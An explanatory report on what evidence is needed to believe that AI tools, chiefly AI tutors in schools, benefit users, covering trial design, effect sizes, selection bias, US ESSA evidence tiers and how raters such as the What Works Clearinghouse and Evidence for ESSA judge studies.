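# What evidence to require before believing that an AI system benefits its users

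## Benefit claims and the terms needed to judge them

A benefit claim is a statement that using an AI system leaves its users better off in some respect than they would otherwise be. Vendors, meaning the companies and non-profits that make or sell these systems, claim that their tools help people learn, work or feel better. Deployers, meaning the school districts, universities, clinics and employers that provide the systems to users, have to decide whether to believe those claims. Much of the evidence comes from education, where schools have bought teaching software for decades and the US government grades the research behind it. There are still few trials of AI in schools, however.

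### A claim of 30% improvement

A typical claim might be that "students who used our AI tutor improved by 30%." Suppose the figure is accurate, and their average mark rose from 50 to 65 out of 100 over a term. Students tend to improve over a term of lessons with or without software. If similar students without the tutor went from 50 to 62, the tutor accounts for only 3 of the 15 marks.

The same thing happens in real data. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one learning session without AI raised students' test scores well above their starting level, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A vendor quoting the AI group's before-and-after gain would have overstated the AI's contribution more than fourfold.

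The comparator is what people without the tool did instead, and a result means little until the reader knows it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google and the maths platform Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Pupils tutored by Google's LearnLM model, with expert tutors checking each message, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who chatted with human tutors alone. A lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is impressive, but the same lead over half an hour of free time would be much less so.

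The 30% claim also leaves out what the test was, how long the students used the tutor, and who they were. Students gain more easily on questions that resemble the ones they practised. A gain after four weeks may not last until the summer. "Students who used our AI tutor" could mean everyone with a log-in or only the few who kept using it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials of AI, offers a check for benefit claims. A sound claim fits into one sentence that names the people, the access they had, the outcome, the estimated effect and its uncertainty, the comparator and the period, and adds that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this form. Among pupils in Years 9 and 10 at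 English secondary schools, four weeks' access to the AI tutor Medly raised scores on a short science test by 2.56 marks out of 35 (plausibly between 1.39 and 3.73), compared with pupils who revised the same topic with other materials of their choice.

The average was 13.95 marks with Medly and 11.39 without. A writer could correctly report this difference as 22% more marks to make it look large, or as 7% of the paper's total marks to make it look small. Readers therefore have good reason to distrust percentages reported without the underlying scores.

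### Use, satisfaction, performance and lasting benefit

Marketing tends to conflate four claims that need different evidence: that people use the tool, like it, do better with it, and are better off afterwards.

Use is the easiest thing to show. According to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), a report by the US education non-profit Bellwether, most AI tools in schools come with counts of log-ins, features used or hours saved, but little evidence on whether anyone learned more. Such counts are proxy measures, which are easy to collect and stand in for the benefit itself.

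Satisfaction is nearly as easy to show. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), a US curriculum reviewer's scan of ten vendors' public materials, found some version of "trusted by", "loved by" or "used by" educators on nearly every site, but almost never any indication of how the vendor had measured that trust. Only one of the ten cited third-party evidence on student outcomes for the AI tool itself. Users' impressions are also a poor guide to learning, because they can understate or overstate it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, access to AI raised students' test scores but not their ratings of their own knowledge, so a survey on that question would have missed the gain.

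Doing better with an AI tool is a benefit, and for some purposes it is enough. If an assistant helps a teacher write an equally good lesson plan in half the time, nobody needs to know how she plans without it. An AI tutor also has to help students learn, because they will eventually sit an exam or do a job without it. Suppose a student solves nine problems out of ten with the tutor open but only five out of ten in the exam, where a similar classmate who never had the tutor solves six. The tutor helped the student do the homework but made her learn less. The usual evidence that students are better off afterwards is unaided performance, meaning how well people do once they no longer have the AI.

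Some developers test these claims separately. The team behind ASSISTments, a maths practice tool that Bellwether describes, uses one kind of study to find out whether teachers trust and use a feature, another to find out whether it changes behaviour, and a third to find out whether it improves learning.

### Randomised trials and quasi-experiments

A randomised trial assigns the tool to people at random. If a computer randomly splits 200 students into two groups of 100, both groups will have roughly equal numbers of keen, bored and privately tutored students. We can then attribute a later difference in average scores to the tool, allowing for some variation due to chance.

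A quasi-experiment compares users with similar non-users without randomly assigning people to either group. Researchers might pair each user with a non-user who had the same mark last year. They can match students only on recorded traits, though, and school records rarely cover determination or a helpful parent. Coursemojo, which makes a classroom AI assistant, found that scores in its pilot classrooms rose more than the district average. The comparison is useful, but the pilot teachers may also have been better than average.

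The What Works Clearinghouse, the US education department's reviewer of education research, treats how people came to receive a programme as a critical feature of a study. It rejects any comparison in which everyone in one group, and no one in the other, has the same teacher, class or school, because no one can then separate the programme's effect from that of the teacher, class or school.

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ by the end. Of the 929 pupils who started the Medly trial, 644 took the final test. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group lost 27.7%. If the pupils who left one group were weaker than those who left the other, part of the measured effect comes from differences between the pupils who remained, not from Medly.

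Researchers often randomise whole classes or schools, because classmates share tools and a teacher cannot easily run two versions of a lesson. Pupils in one class have the same teacher and resemble each other, so each extra classmate adds less information than a new pupil from elsewhere would. The equivalent number of individually randomised pupils is the total number of pupils divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 20 classes of 25 and a ρ of one eighth, the divisor is 4, so the trial's 500 pupils provide about as much information as 125 pupils randomised individually.

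### Effect size, uncertainty and significance

Marks out of 35 aren't comparable with marks on another test, so researchers calculate an effect size. They divide the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the groups average 52 and 50 on a test with an SD of 20, the effect size is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 SD. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The Medly effect was 0.33 SD, which moves the same student to about the 63rd.

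An older rule of thumb calls 0.2 SD small and 0.8 large, but it comes from psychology experiments done more than 50 years ago, mostly on US students. The education researcher Matthew Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD in trials of education programmes. The Center for Global Development reports that he classes effects above 0.20 SD as large and those below 0.05 SD as small. Failure is common in these programmes, and Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of effects on standardised tests were below 0.05 SD.

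A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with a study's data. In a simple trial with n students in each group, the usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(2/n) SD on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.10 SD and each group has 100 students, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38, so the tool might harm students or help them substantially. With 1,000 students per group, it runs from 0.01 to 0.19. In the Medly trial, the 115 biology pupils had the largest estimate, 0.52 SD, but also the widest interval, from 0.19 to 0.84. The interval for all 644 pupils was 0.18 to 0.48.

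By convention, a result is statistically significant if a useless tool would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time, which normally means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Significance depends on the size of the study as much as on the size of the effect. With 10,000 students per group, a difference of 0.03 SD is significant, though it lifts a median student only to the 51st percentile. With 100 per group, a true effect of 0.10 SD will usually not reach significance, so a non-significant result does not show that the tool has no effect. The American Statistical Association's principles, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), state that significance does not measure an effect's size or importance, and that no policy decision should rest only on passing a threshold. For new claims about AI, *Principles and Guidelines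 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5%.

A vendor that measures 20 outcomes for a useless tool can also expect one of them to be significant by chance. Preregistration, which means publishing the outcomes and the analysis plan before anyone knows the results, lets outsiders see the other 19. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports a preregistered trial of a health programme for university employees, which examined 42 outcomes after a year. Two effects were significant after correcting for the number of tests: more employees had ever had a health screening, and more believed that management gave priority to health and safety. Reporting only those two would have made the programme look more effective than the full results did.

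### The offer and the use

Usually, some people who could use a tool don't. To measure the effect of offering a tool, researchers compare everyone assigned it with everyone not assigned it, whether or not they used it, which they call intention to treat. If the tool works, the effect on those who used it is larger, because the average no longer includes non-users.

Suppose a district gives 200 students access to a tutor, 100 of them use it, and the offer raises the average score of all 200 by 0.05 SD. If the offer had no effect on the 100 who didn't use the tutor, the average effect on users is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10 SD. But if non-users gain 0.02 SD because classmates share explanations with them, the users' gain is only 0.08 SD. If non-users instead lose 0.02 SD because the teacher now spends her time on log-in problems, the users' gain is 0.12 SD.

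When some of the control group also use the tool, the effect of the offer is divided by the difference in take-up between the two groups. The result estimates the effect on people whose use depended on the offer. Schochet and Chiang (2009), in *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average Causal Effect Parameter*, set out the method for education trials. A district buying licences for every student should look first at the effect of the offer, because it is paying to offer the tool. A parent who will sit with the child every evening has more reason to look at the effect on users.

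### Why keen users mislead

Comparing users with non-users looks like a shortcut to the effect on users. The wellness trial shows how badly it can go wrong. Jones and colleagues offered the programme to 3,300 employees, 56% of whom completed its screening and health assessment, and withheld it from a control group of 1,534. They then analysed the same data in both ways. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, gives the first-year figures:

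| Outcome | Took part | Did not take part | Offered the programme | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits a year | 7.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Ran in a local race | 9.2% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Monthly health spending | $525 | $657 | $576 | $568 |
| Left the job | 7.2% | 15.4% | 10.8% | 12.0% |

The randomised groups hardly differed in gym visits or departures, but comparing participants with non-participants would suggest that the programme doubled gym visits and halved departures. This is because healthier people signed up. In the year before the programme began, future participants already had medical bills $1,384 lower than non-participants. Even after statistical adjustment with a long list of controls, participation still seemed to save $103.80 a month, while the randomised estimate for participants was an added cost of $52.30, not clearly different from zero. A second trial,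 which J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* summarises, randomised whole worksites of a retail chain and also found no effect on health or spending.

In education, the equivalent phrase is "students who used the program as recommended". Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* documents its use in several vendors' reports. Khan Academy's researchers found an effect of 0.26 SD among such students, who made up 4.7% of the total. Even if the software caused all of that gain and the other students gained nothing, the average effect across all students would be about 0.01 SD. The estimates in the Medly trial also grew when Harrison and colleagues included only pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions, but they declined to call the pattern causal.

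The bias can also make a tool look worse than it is. In the proof-writing course studied in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), less confident students sent the AI chatbot more messages, and heavier users scored lower on the next exam. Usage data alone cannot show whether the chatbot did their thinking for them or struggling students asked for more help.

### Benefit evaluations and safety evaluations

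A benefit evaluation measures what happens to people. A safety evaluation measures how often and how badly a system does harm, usually by testing the system itself. Two common kinds are benchmark tests, which score a model's outputs on a fixed set of questions, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Neither assigns some people to use the tool and others to go without it, so neither can show that anyone learned more. A benefit trial, however, can easily miss rare harms. If an AI tutor gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 conversations, a trial with 2,000 conversations has about an 82% chance of missing such replies entirely. A single study can measure both benefit and harm, as Google and Eedi's did by having human tutors vet every message while measuring what pupils could solve later.

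Different people produce and check the two kinds of evidence. AI developers and safety researchers run most tests of the model. Outside bodies assess finished products. For example, Digital Promise, a US non-profit, certifies them for bias and transparency, and Common Sense Media rates their risks to children. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system should be released, and deployers use them to screen products. University researchers, vendors, and evaluators hired by vendors produce the benefit studies, as when Medly hired Harrison and colleagues' organisation. The What Works Clearinghouse reviews some of these studies, and school districts rely on its verdicts.

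Independent checks are much more developed for safety than for benefit. EdReports found no standard way to compare whether AI features improve learning. Common Sense Media had rated the learning potential of more than 2,800 products, but in January 2026 it paused those reviews to concentrate on AI risk. A school that asks a vendor for independent evidence is therefore likely to receive a privacy or bias certificate, which is not evidence for the 30% figure.

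### The deployer's decision

A deployer can adopt a tool for everyone, try it with some users first, or not adopt it. It can sensibly start with any evidence rating the vendor cites, because the studies behind the rating may predate the product's AI features. The deployer then names the outcome and comparator it cares about, preferably before seeing which ones the vendor picked. Past trials of classroom software and AI tutors give a realistic range for the effect, and the deployer should discount the vendor's own figure if the vendor paid for the study. The deployer next checks whether the result still holds for the current model and for its own users. The estimate is solid enough to use only after these checks. The deployer can then decide how much proof it needs, given what the tool costs and how easily it could drop the tool, and weigh the likely benefit against the safety findings.

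## What an education evidence rating certifies

US vendors asked for evidence often cite a tier, such as "ESSA Tier 1" or "ESSA Level IV". ESSA is the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools, and its evidence tiers grade the design and results of the studies behind a product. The top three tiers certify that at least one study of a certain type found a statistically significant benefit, while the lowest certifies only that there are grounds to expect one.

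### The four tiers in the law

The Act counts an activity as "evidence-based" if it meets any one of four standards. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) reproduces the legal wording and adds the criteria the department applies when choosing among applicants for competitive grants.

| Tier | What the law asks for | What the department adds for competitive grants |
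|---|---|---|
| Strong | A significant effect in "at least one well-designed and well-implemented experimental study" | At least 350 people, more than one site, and no overriding significant negative effects |
| Moderate | A significant effect in at least one good quasi-experiment | The same conditions as for strong evidence |
| Promising | A significant effect in at least one good correlational study "with statistical controls for selection bias" | No minimum size |
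| Demonstrates a rationale | Research suggesting that a benefit is likely, plus "ongoing efforts to examine the effects" | A logic model (an outline of how the product should work) informed by research |

A correlational study might test whether students who use a product more get better marks, after adjusting for recorded differences between them. The wellness trial in the previous section shows how misleading the result can be even after adjustment.

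For strong evidence, the department also wants the study's sample to overlap with both the kind of students and the kind of setting the applicant has in mind. For moderate evidence, overlap with either is enough. The same trial can therefore be strong evidence for one district and weaker evidence for another, but a vendor's website shows both districts the same tier.

### How the What Works Clearinghouse judges a study

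The department's criteria rely on the What Works Clearinghouse. Its current handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022) uses a research rating for how well a study could measure an effect and a separate effectiveness rating for what the study found. A randomised trial can meet the standards "without reservations", but a quasi-experiment can only meet them "with reservations", however closely the researchers matched the groups.

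Much of the research rating depends on two checks, attrition and baseline equivalence, which the What Works Clearinghouse's *Special Features* page defines. Attrition is the loss of people whom the researchers randomised but could not include in the analysis. Baseline equivalence is how similar the groups were at the start. Reviewers consider total dropout together with the gap in dropout between the groups, and generally tolerate a smaller gap when total dropout is higher. A trial that loses too many people can still pass with reservations if the remaining groups started out alike. The study fails if those groups differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations at the start, and the researchers must adjust for a difference of between 0.05 and 0.25.

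A well-run trial that finds no benefit can earn the highest research rating. "Our study meets What Works Clearinghouse standards" is therefore a claim about the study's quality, and a buyer still has to ask what the study found.

### Evidence for ESSA, step by step

A district can look up a particular product on Evidence for ESSA, a public website run by a research centre at Johns Hopkins University. It rates school programmes in reading, maths, science, attendance, social-emotional learning and family engagement. Its *Standards and Procedures* (2026), which took effect in June 2026 as Version 3, sets out how reviewers decide the ratings.

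Reviewers first check whether a study is eligible. It must come from US schools, date from 2000 or later, and run for at least 10 weeks, or 8 weeks for science and family engagement. It must also compare the programme with schools' ordinary practice. Reviewers reject before-and-after figures with no comparison group and comparisons with a state's average gain. They also reject studies in which researchers gave help that ordinary schools couldn't get, such as graduate students assisting in class every day.

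The Medly trial would fail at this stage because it lasted four weeks and took place in England. If it were a product's only trial, Evidence for ESSA would list the product under "No Studies Met Inclusion Requirements", the same label it uses for products that nobody has studied. A missing rating is therefore poor evidence that a product doesn't work.

Reviewers next check how the researchers formed the groups. A randomised trial can reach Strong. A quasi-experiment can reach Moderate if the researchers defined both groups from everyone with a baseline score, because reviewers can then see who dropped out. If the researchers started with only the students who had both baseline and later scores, the study can reach no higher than Promising. Studies that use only published averages for schools, districts or states are also capped at Promising, and an independent evaluator must carry them out.

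In a quasi-experiment, the groups must differ by less than 0.25 SD on an earlier test and by less than 0.5 SD on at least three characteristics, such as disability or economic disadvantage. Small randomised trials must pass a similar check on earlier achievement, but large ones do not have to.

One of the most useful things a Version 3 rating guarantees is that the analysis was not restricted to heavy users. In a quasi-experiment, the product's group must include every student who had any exposure to it, and reviewers reject comparisons between students who received a specified "dose" and students who received nothing. Figures for "students who used the program as recommended" therefore can't earn a rating.

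The dropout rule is looser. For Strong and Moderate ratings, the two groups' dropout rates may differ by up to 15 percentage points, with no cap on total dropout. In the Medly trial, they differed by 5.5 points. Suppose a product has no effect, nobody leaves the control group, and the weakest 15% of the product's users leave before the final test. If scores follow a bell curve, the remaining users will average 0.27 SD above the control group, which Kraft would class as a large effect. Dropout is rarely this uneven, and adjusting for earlier scores removes part of the error, but a district should ask for the dropout figures even when a product has a top rating.

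Reviewers then check the outcome measure, which should be a standardised test or another measure independent of the programme. They accept a developer's own test only with evidence that it doesn't favour the programme's students, which is sensible because such tests tend to show larger effects.

Evidence for ESSA requires 350 students and at least two schools for a Strong or Moderate rating. The two-school minimum is more lenient than the department's standard, which gives states, cities, school districts and college campuses as examples of separate sites. A vendor can also pool several smaller studies to reach 350 students. A Promising rating requires only two teachers and 30 students in each group.

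Finally, the study must show a significant positive effect on at least one outcome. Earlier versions of the standards required the effect to appear across a band of grades. Under Version 3, a single grade is enough if its students meet the other conditions by themselves. A programme can also earn the rating from its results at a single site, in a single cohort, or among the students who were furthest behind. Evidence for ESSA gives the example of a study in Kansas and Iowa with no significant effect overall. If the Kansas results qualify for Moderate and the Iowa results are not significant in either direction, the programme is rated Moderate, though the website reports the average effect across both states.

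Significant negative effects can override a positive one in the same subject or domain. Null results, which are not significant in either direction, do not count as negative.

### One significant result among many

Every extra grade, site, cohort or study gives a product with no effect another chance of a positive result by luck. At the usual threshold, such a product produces a significant difference in 5% of tests, and half of those differences are positive. The chance of at least one significant positive result in n independent tests is therefore 1 − 0.975ⁿ. On the strictest reading of the override rule, any significant negative result cancels the rating. The chance of at least one significant positive result and no significant negative one is 0.975ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ, which is the probability of no significant negative result minus the probability of no significant result of either kind.

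| Independent tests of a useless product | At least one significant positive result | The same, with no significant negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 11% |
| 10 | 22% | 18% |
| 20 | 40% | 24% |

The veto makes little difference when a product has had only a few tests, but it matters a good deal when there have been many. A useless product that goes through dozens of tests will probably get a negative result as well as a positive one, so with the veto its chance of earning the rating never rises much above 25%.

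If half of 100 products are useless and each of the others has a 50% chance of passing any one test, about 26 products would qualify for a rating after one test each, and one of those would be useless. After 20 tests each, about 62 would qualify, and 12 of those would be useless, even with the veto.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests within one study usually aren't. For example, a test on students who are behind uses some of the same students as the test on the full sample. This overlap makes a lucky positive result somewhat less likely, but it also makes a negative result that would cancel it less likely. The size rule protects better against luck. For a Strong or Moderate rating, each grade or site needs its own 350 students, so only a very large study, or a long series of them, could provide 20 chances of a lucky result.

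When a properly analysed study finds nothing significant, Evidence for ESSA's reviewers check whether it could still qualify as Promising by reanalysing it as though classmates were no more alike than other students. In the earlier example of 20 classes of 25, this halves the apparent margin of error and raises a useless product's chance of a significant positive result in a single test from 2.5% to about 16%. Evidence for ESSA acknowledges that this method overstates significance and advises readers to treat Promising ratings as preliminary.

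The rating's defenders could reply that reviewers do not simply take the vendor's best study. They accept submissions, but they also search databases, journals, publishers' websites and states' lists of approved programmes. The effect size on the website is an average over all eligible studies, significant or not, so null results lower it even though they leave the tier unchanged. Congress set the rule about one study as a minimum, and a district may ask for more. The department's guidance encourages this by suggesting that schools look at what most studies of a product have found.

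This is a fair defence of the reviewers, but the tier is still a poor summary of the evidence. A programme with one trial showing an effect of 0.25 SD and nine equally large trials showing an effect of zero would be rated Strong, even though its average effect is 0.025 SD. Reviewers also can't find a disappointing trial that the vendor never wrote up, unless the vendor preregistered it.

A second good study would strengthen the evidence far more than a higher tier would. If a useless product were tested in two independent trials, each with a single planned outcome, both would show a significant positive result about once in 1,600 attempts. Evidence for ESSA gives a badge to programmes with at least two studies that meet its Strong standard, and a district should give that badge much more weight than a Strong rating alone.

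### Padlocks for a body of studies

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, grades evidence so that one lucky trial matters much less. Its Teaching and Learning Toolkit covers general approaches, such as feedback or one-to-one tuition, and awards each up to five padlocks for the combined strength of all eligible studies. An approach with more studies starts with more padlocks. It loses some if a large share of the studies were not randomised, if people connected with the approach ran many of them, or if the results vary widely for no known reason. The Toolkit reports the cost and the average effect, in months of extra progress, separately from the padlocks, so a reader can see when an approach has strong evidence but a small benefit.

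The foundation also awards up to five padlocks to individual trials it funds, based on features such as design, size and dropout. A trial that finds no benefit can earn all five, but it would not qualify the product for any of the US tiers.

The Toolkit rates approaches, not products, which limits its use to someone choosing software. Five padlocks for an approach would not show that a particular AI tutor carries it out well. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Changing how we think about ‘what works’* notes that even when evaluators test a particular programme, they usually test it as a package of teaching methods, materials and training, which makes it hard to know which part helped. The foundation now describes programmes using 78 components. Instant feedback from an adaptive tutoring programme belongs to the same component as a teacher's comments to pupils while they write. This makes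 comparisons easier, but a buyer can't assume that the software's feedback is as good as the teacher's.

### What the tier leaves out

A Strong rating does not show how large the benefit is. In the smallest trial that can earn one, with 175 individually randomised students in each group, the 95% interval extends about 0.21 SD on either side of the estimate. Adjusting for an earlier test that explains half the variation in scores would narrow this to about 0.15 SD. A product whose true effect is 0.10 SD, the median in Kraft's collection of trials, can therefore pass such a trial only if chance inflates its estimate by about half or more. The reported effect will then be too high, even if the product deserves the rating.

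An evidence rating also doesn't cover cost. In the department's guidance, whether the likely outcomes justify the cost and whether something cheaper would work as well are separate questions. Even the price of AI features can be hard to find. EdReports found that vendors disclosed little about whether they include these features in a product's base price or sell them separately.

A tier also gives little information about which version of the product the researchers studied. Evidence for ESSA accepts studies going back to 2000, and the reasons it gives for reclassifying a programme are new standards and additional studies, not new releases of the software. If a maths program earned its rating in a 2016 trial and gained a chatbot in 2026, the rating would be based on the version without the chatbot. The trial couldn't show whether the chatbot improves the program or gives students the answers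 to exercises they used to work through themselves.

EdReports found that vendors often cite research on their established products that predates the AI features. Some put the older product's results on the page that advertises the AI version. A district can ask for the study and check whether the students in it used the AI feature.

### "Evidence-based" without an outcome study

Because the Act accepts any of its four standards, a product can legally be "evidence-based" before anyone has measured its effect on students. Suppose a start-up builds an AI writing tutor and draws a diagram in which quick feedback leads to more revision and more revision leads to better essays. The company cites published research on feedback from teachers and begins a study of its own. The tutor can now claim the lowest tier. The Act's definition sets no deadline for the study's results and no consequence if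 they are bad.

Such a tier makes sense because new products can't have trial results at launch, and requiring them would keep schools from ever trying anything new. A clear account of how a product should work also gives evaluators something to test. The problem is that "evidence-based" covers both a product with two large trials and one with only a diagram of how it should work.

Established companies use the tier too. Instructure's *Resource Center* explains why Canvas, the company's widely used course management platform, meets Level IV. That claim doesn't require evidence that students learn more with Canvas. Evidence for ESSA leaves Level IV, the lowest tier, out of its ratings, so a district that sees "ESSA Level IV" knows that the rating came from somewhere else.

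### How few tools have evidence at any tier

Instructure's *2026 Evidence Report*, written with the non-profit InnovateEDU, examined 150 widely used classroom technologies. The researchers chose them from usage data for August to December 2025 and included both educational software and general consumer products. According to Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence*, 40% of the educational tools had evidence that fit an ESSA tier, compared with 2% of the consumer tools.

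Of the 40% of educational tools with "ESSA evidence", few were in the higher tiers. Only 2% of all the educational tools, or at most three products, reached the top tier, while 5% reached the second and 14% the third. The remaining 19% were in the lowest tier, so nearly half of the tools with "ESSA evidence" did not need to have shown any benefit. About one in five of these educational tools, which were among the most popular in US schools, had a positive result.

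Instructure has an interest in these findings because it sells "Evidence as a Service" to other companies and benefits if districts start to demand ratings. But it also has reason to present the tiers as meaningful, and its own figures show how little most of them contain. The analysis covers classroom technology in general. The EdReports scan of September 2026 is a better guide to AI features, and it found that only one vendor in ten had outside evidence on student outcomes. Several of the others pointed to their membership of alliances for responsible AI in education, which publish principles but do not test members' products.

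Districts put little pressure on vendors to do better. *U.S. State of EdTech 2026*, from CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, reports that 56% of districts require vendors to provide safety information, and that fewer require them to say whether a product's design is based on evidence.

### Who does the rating now

The What Works Clearinghouse belongs to the Institute of Education Sciences, the education department's research arm, which lost most of its staff in 2025. That February the department cancelled many research contracts. It published no detailed list, but Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) reports that people familiar with the programmes said the clearinghouse was among those affected. One cancelled contract, worth $23.3 million, was to help outside evaluators of federally funded projects. It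 ran for less than a month, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)* page.

In December 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Institute of Education Sciences* that 170 of the institute's 192 staff had left and 108 contracts had been terminated. The institute has since hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off. GAO concluded that the Education Department had not understood what staff the institute needed. Blake (2026) reports in *Layoffs Put Education Department's Research Arm "At Risk"* that a department spokesperson responded that the auditors had ignored "the bigger picture".

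The clearinghouse nevertheless completed 271 study reviews between October 2025 and early February 2026, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Updated Study Review Protocol and new study reviews available* (2026). Most vendors can't count on having their studies reviewed. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Review Protocols* page describes reviews of studies that applicants cite in federal grant competitions, studies the department funded, and studies found in its searches on a chosen topic.

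New official product ratings may stop appearing. In February 2026, *Reimagining the Institute of Education Sciences*, a reform report from the Institute of Education Sciences, recommended that the clearinghouse stop its ad hoc reviews of individual studies and programmes. It would concentrate on practice guides, which advise teachers on methods, and encourage outside organisations to vet popular products by its criteria. According to the report, a comprehensive review can take up to three years, and the clearinghouse has been losing users. That delay is a serious problem for AI products, which may change several times before a review appears. It is unclear whether the institute will follow the advice, since GAO found ten months later that it had still not settled on a strategic direction.

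If it does, vendors will have more reason to rely on evidence from practice guides. Under the department's grant criteria, a strongly supported recommendation in a practice guide counts as strong evidence for the practice. A company whose AI tutor uses a recommended method could cite the guide without having tested the tutor. The guide would support the method but would not establish whether the tutor applies it well enough to help anyone.

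Universities, non-profits and companies would do more of the rating of actual products. They can do this well. Evidence for ESSA, for example, publishes its rules and sends a study to an outside reviewer when the study's author works at Johns Hopkins or the university has ties to the programme. But the Act's definition of "evidence-based" does not name an official rater, and a vendor can describe its own product as Tier 1. Before relying on a tier, a district should find out who assigned it, which version of which standards they used, and which study they based it on.

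## Choosing the outcome and the comparison

After a district finds the study behind a rating, it has to check whether the researchers measured an outcome the district cares about and compared the product with something the district might otherwise use.

### Making a claim testable

The claim "Our AI tutor helps students learn maths" is too vague to test. Before looking at any results, a deployer has to specify the users, outcome, comparator, period and smallest benefit worth having. A school might write: "If we give Year 9 pupils the tutor for two maths lessons a week from September to March, they will score at least 0.10 SD higher on the spring exam, taken without AI, than similar pupils who spend those lessons on our existing practice software."

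Naming the users includes deciding who is supposed to benefit. Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe two trials of AI for teachers in their November 2026 Stanford review of 52 causal studies of generative AI in education. In England, science teachers who prepared lessons with ChatGPT saved 25 minutes a week with no detectable loss of quality. In Turkey, giving teachers an AI assistant reduced their pupils' motivation, and exam scores fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. A school that measured only teachers' time would have missed the harm to pupils.

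The measurement period matters because early gains can disappear. In a Turkish online economics course with 28,833 students, personalised AI messages slightly raised midterm scores but had no significant effect on final exam scores.

The smallest effect worth having depends on the tool's total cost, and the licence fee is often the smallest part of that. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite an estimate that spending an extra $1,000 per pupil each year for four years raises test scores by 0.031 SD. At that rate, a $30 annual licence would need to add only about 0.001 SD to match the return on ordinary school spending.

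Lost lesson time matters much more. Suppose pupils normally gain 0.40 SD a year from five maths lessons a week, and each lesson contributes equally. Two of those lessons produce 0.16 SD of the gain, so a tutor that replaces them must produce at least that much for pupils to learn as much as before. A trial that compares the tutor with the lessons it replaces already accounts for this loss, but a trial that adds tutoring to normal lessons does not.

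The deployer should compare its minimum with the whole confidence interval. If the minimum is 0.10 SD, an interval from 0.12 to 0.30 supports adoption and one from −0.05 to 0.06 counts against it. An interval from −0.05 to 0.25 leaves the question open, as small trials usually do. A simple trial needs about 1,570 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result when the true effect is 0.10 SD.

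### Six outcomes, from weakest to strongest

| Outcome | Example | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Pupils log in three times a week | They may log in to get answers |
| Satisfaction | Pupils rate the tutor 4.5 out of 5 | Easy work can feel like learning |
| Performance with the AI | Homework marks rise | The AI may have done the homework |
| Unaided performance at once | Pupils do better on a test that afternoon | They may soon forget what they learned |
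| Unaided performance later | Pupils do better on the spring exam | The exam may have little bearing on what they do next |
| A result that matters in life | More pupils finish a degree or find work | It takes years, and many other things affect it |

Improvement on one outcome often doesn't carry over to another. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which teachers received AI summaries of their classes' progress. Their students started and completed more assignments, but their scores did not improve. In another trial, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave better feedback on essays, and students' revisions improved, but the students did not do significantly better on a later test.

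It makes sense for a deployer to choose the strongest outcome that it can measure before it has to decide. A school can't wait ten years to see whether an AI tutor affects its pupils' wages, and the effect of one product would be hard to detect by then. For most schools, the strongest practical outcome is an exam that pupils take without the tutor, some weeks or months after using it. Walker and colleagues found that the research does not yet show whether AI tools produce long-term learning gains.

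Unaided skill matters even at work if employees have to check the AI's output or work without it, though performance with the AI may otherwise be enough. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and then scored substantially worse on an unaided test.

The choice of outcome also matters for wellbeing tools. Walker and colleagues also describe a six-week trial with 486 US undergraduates, in which an AI wellbeing app improved resilience and reduced loneliness but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. A university trying to make students less lonely could reasonably count that as a success, but a clinic that treats depression could not.

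### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

The clearest case of conflicting outcomes comes from a Turkish high school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two maths tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). Both tutors ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One was a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The other had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints but never the full answer.

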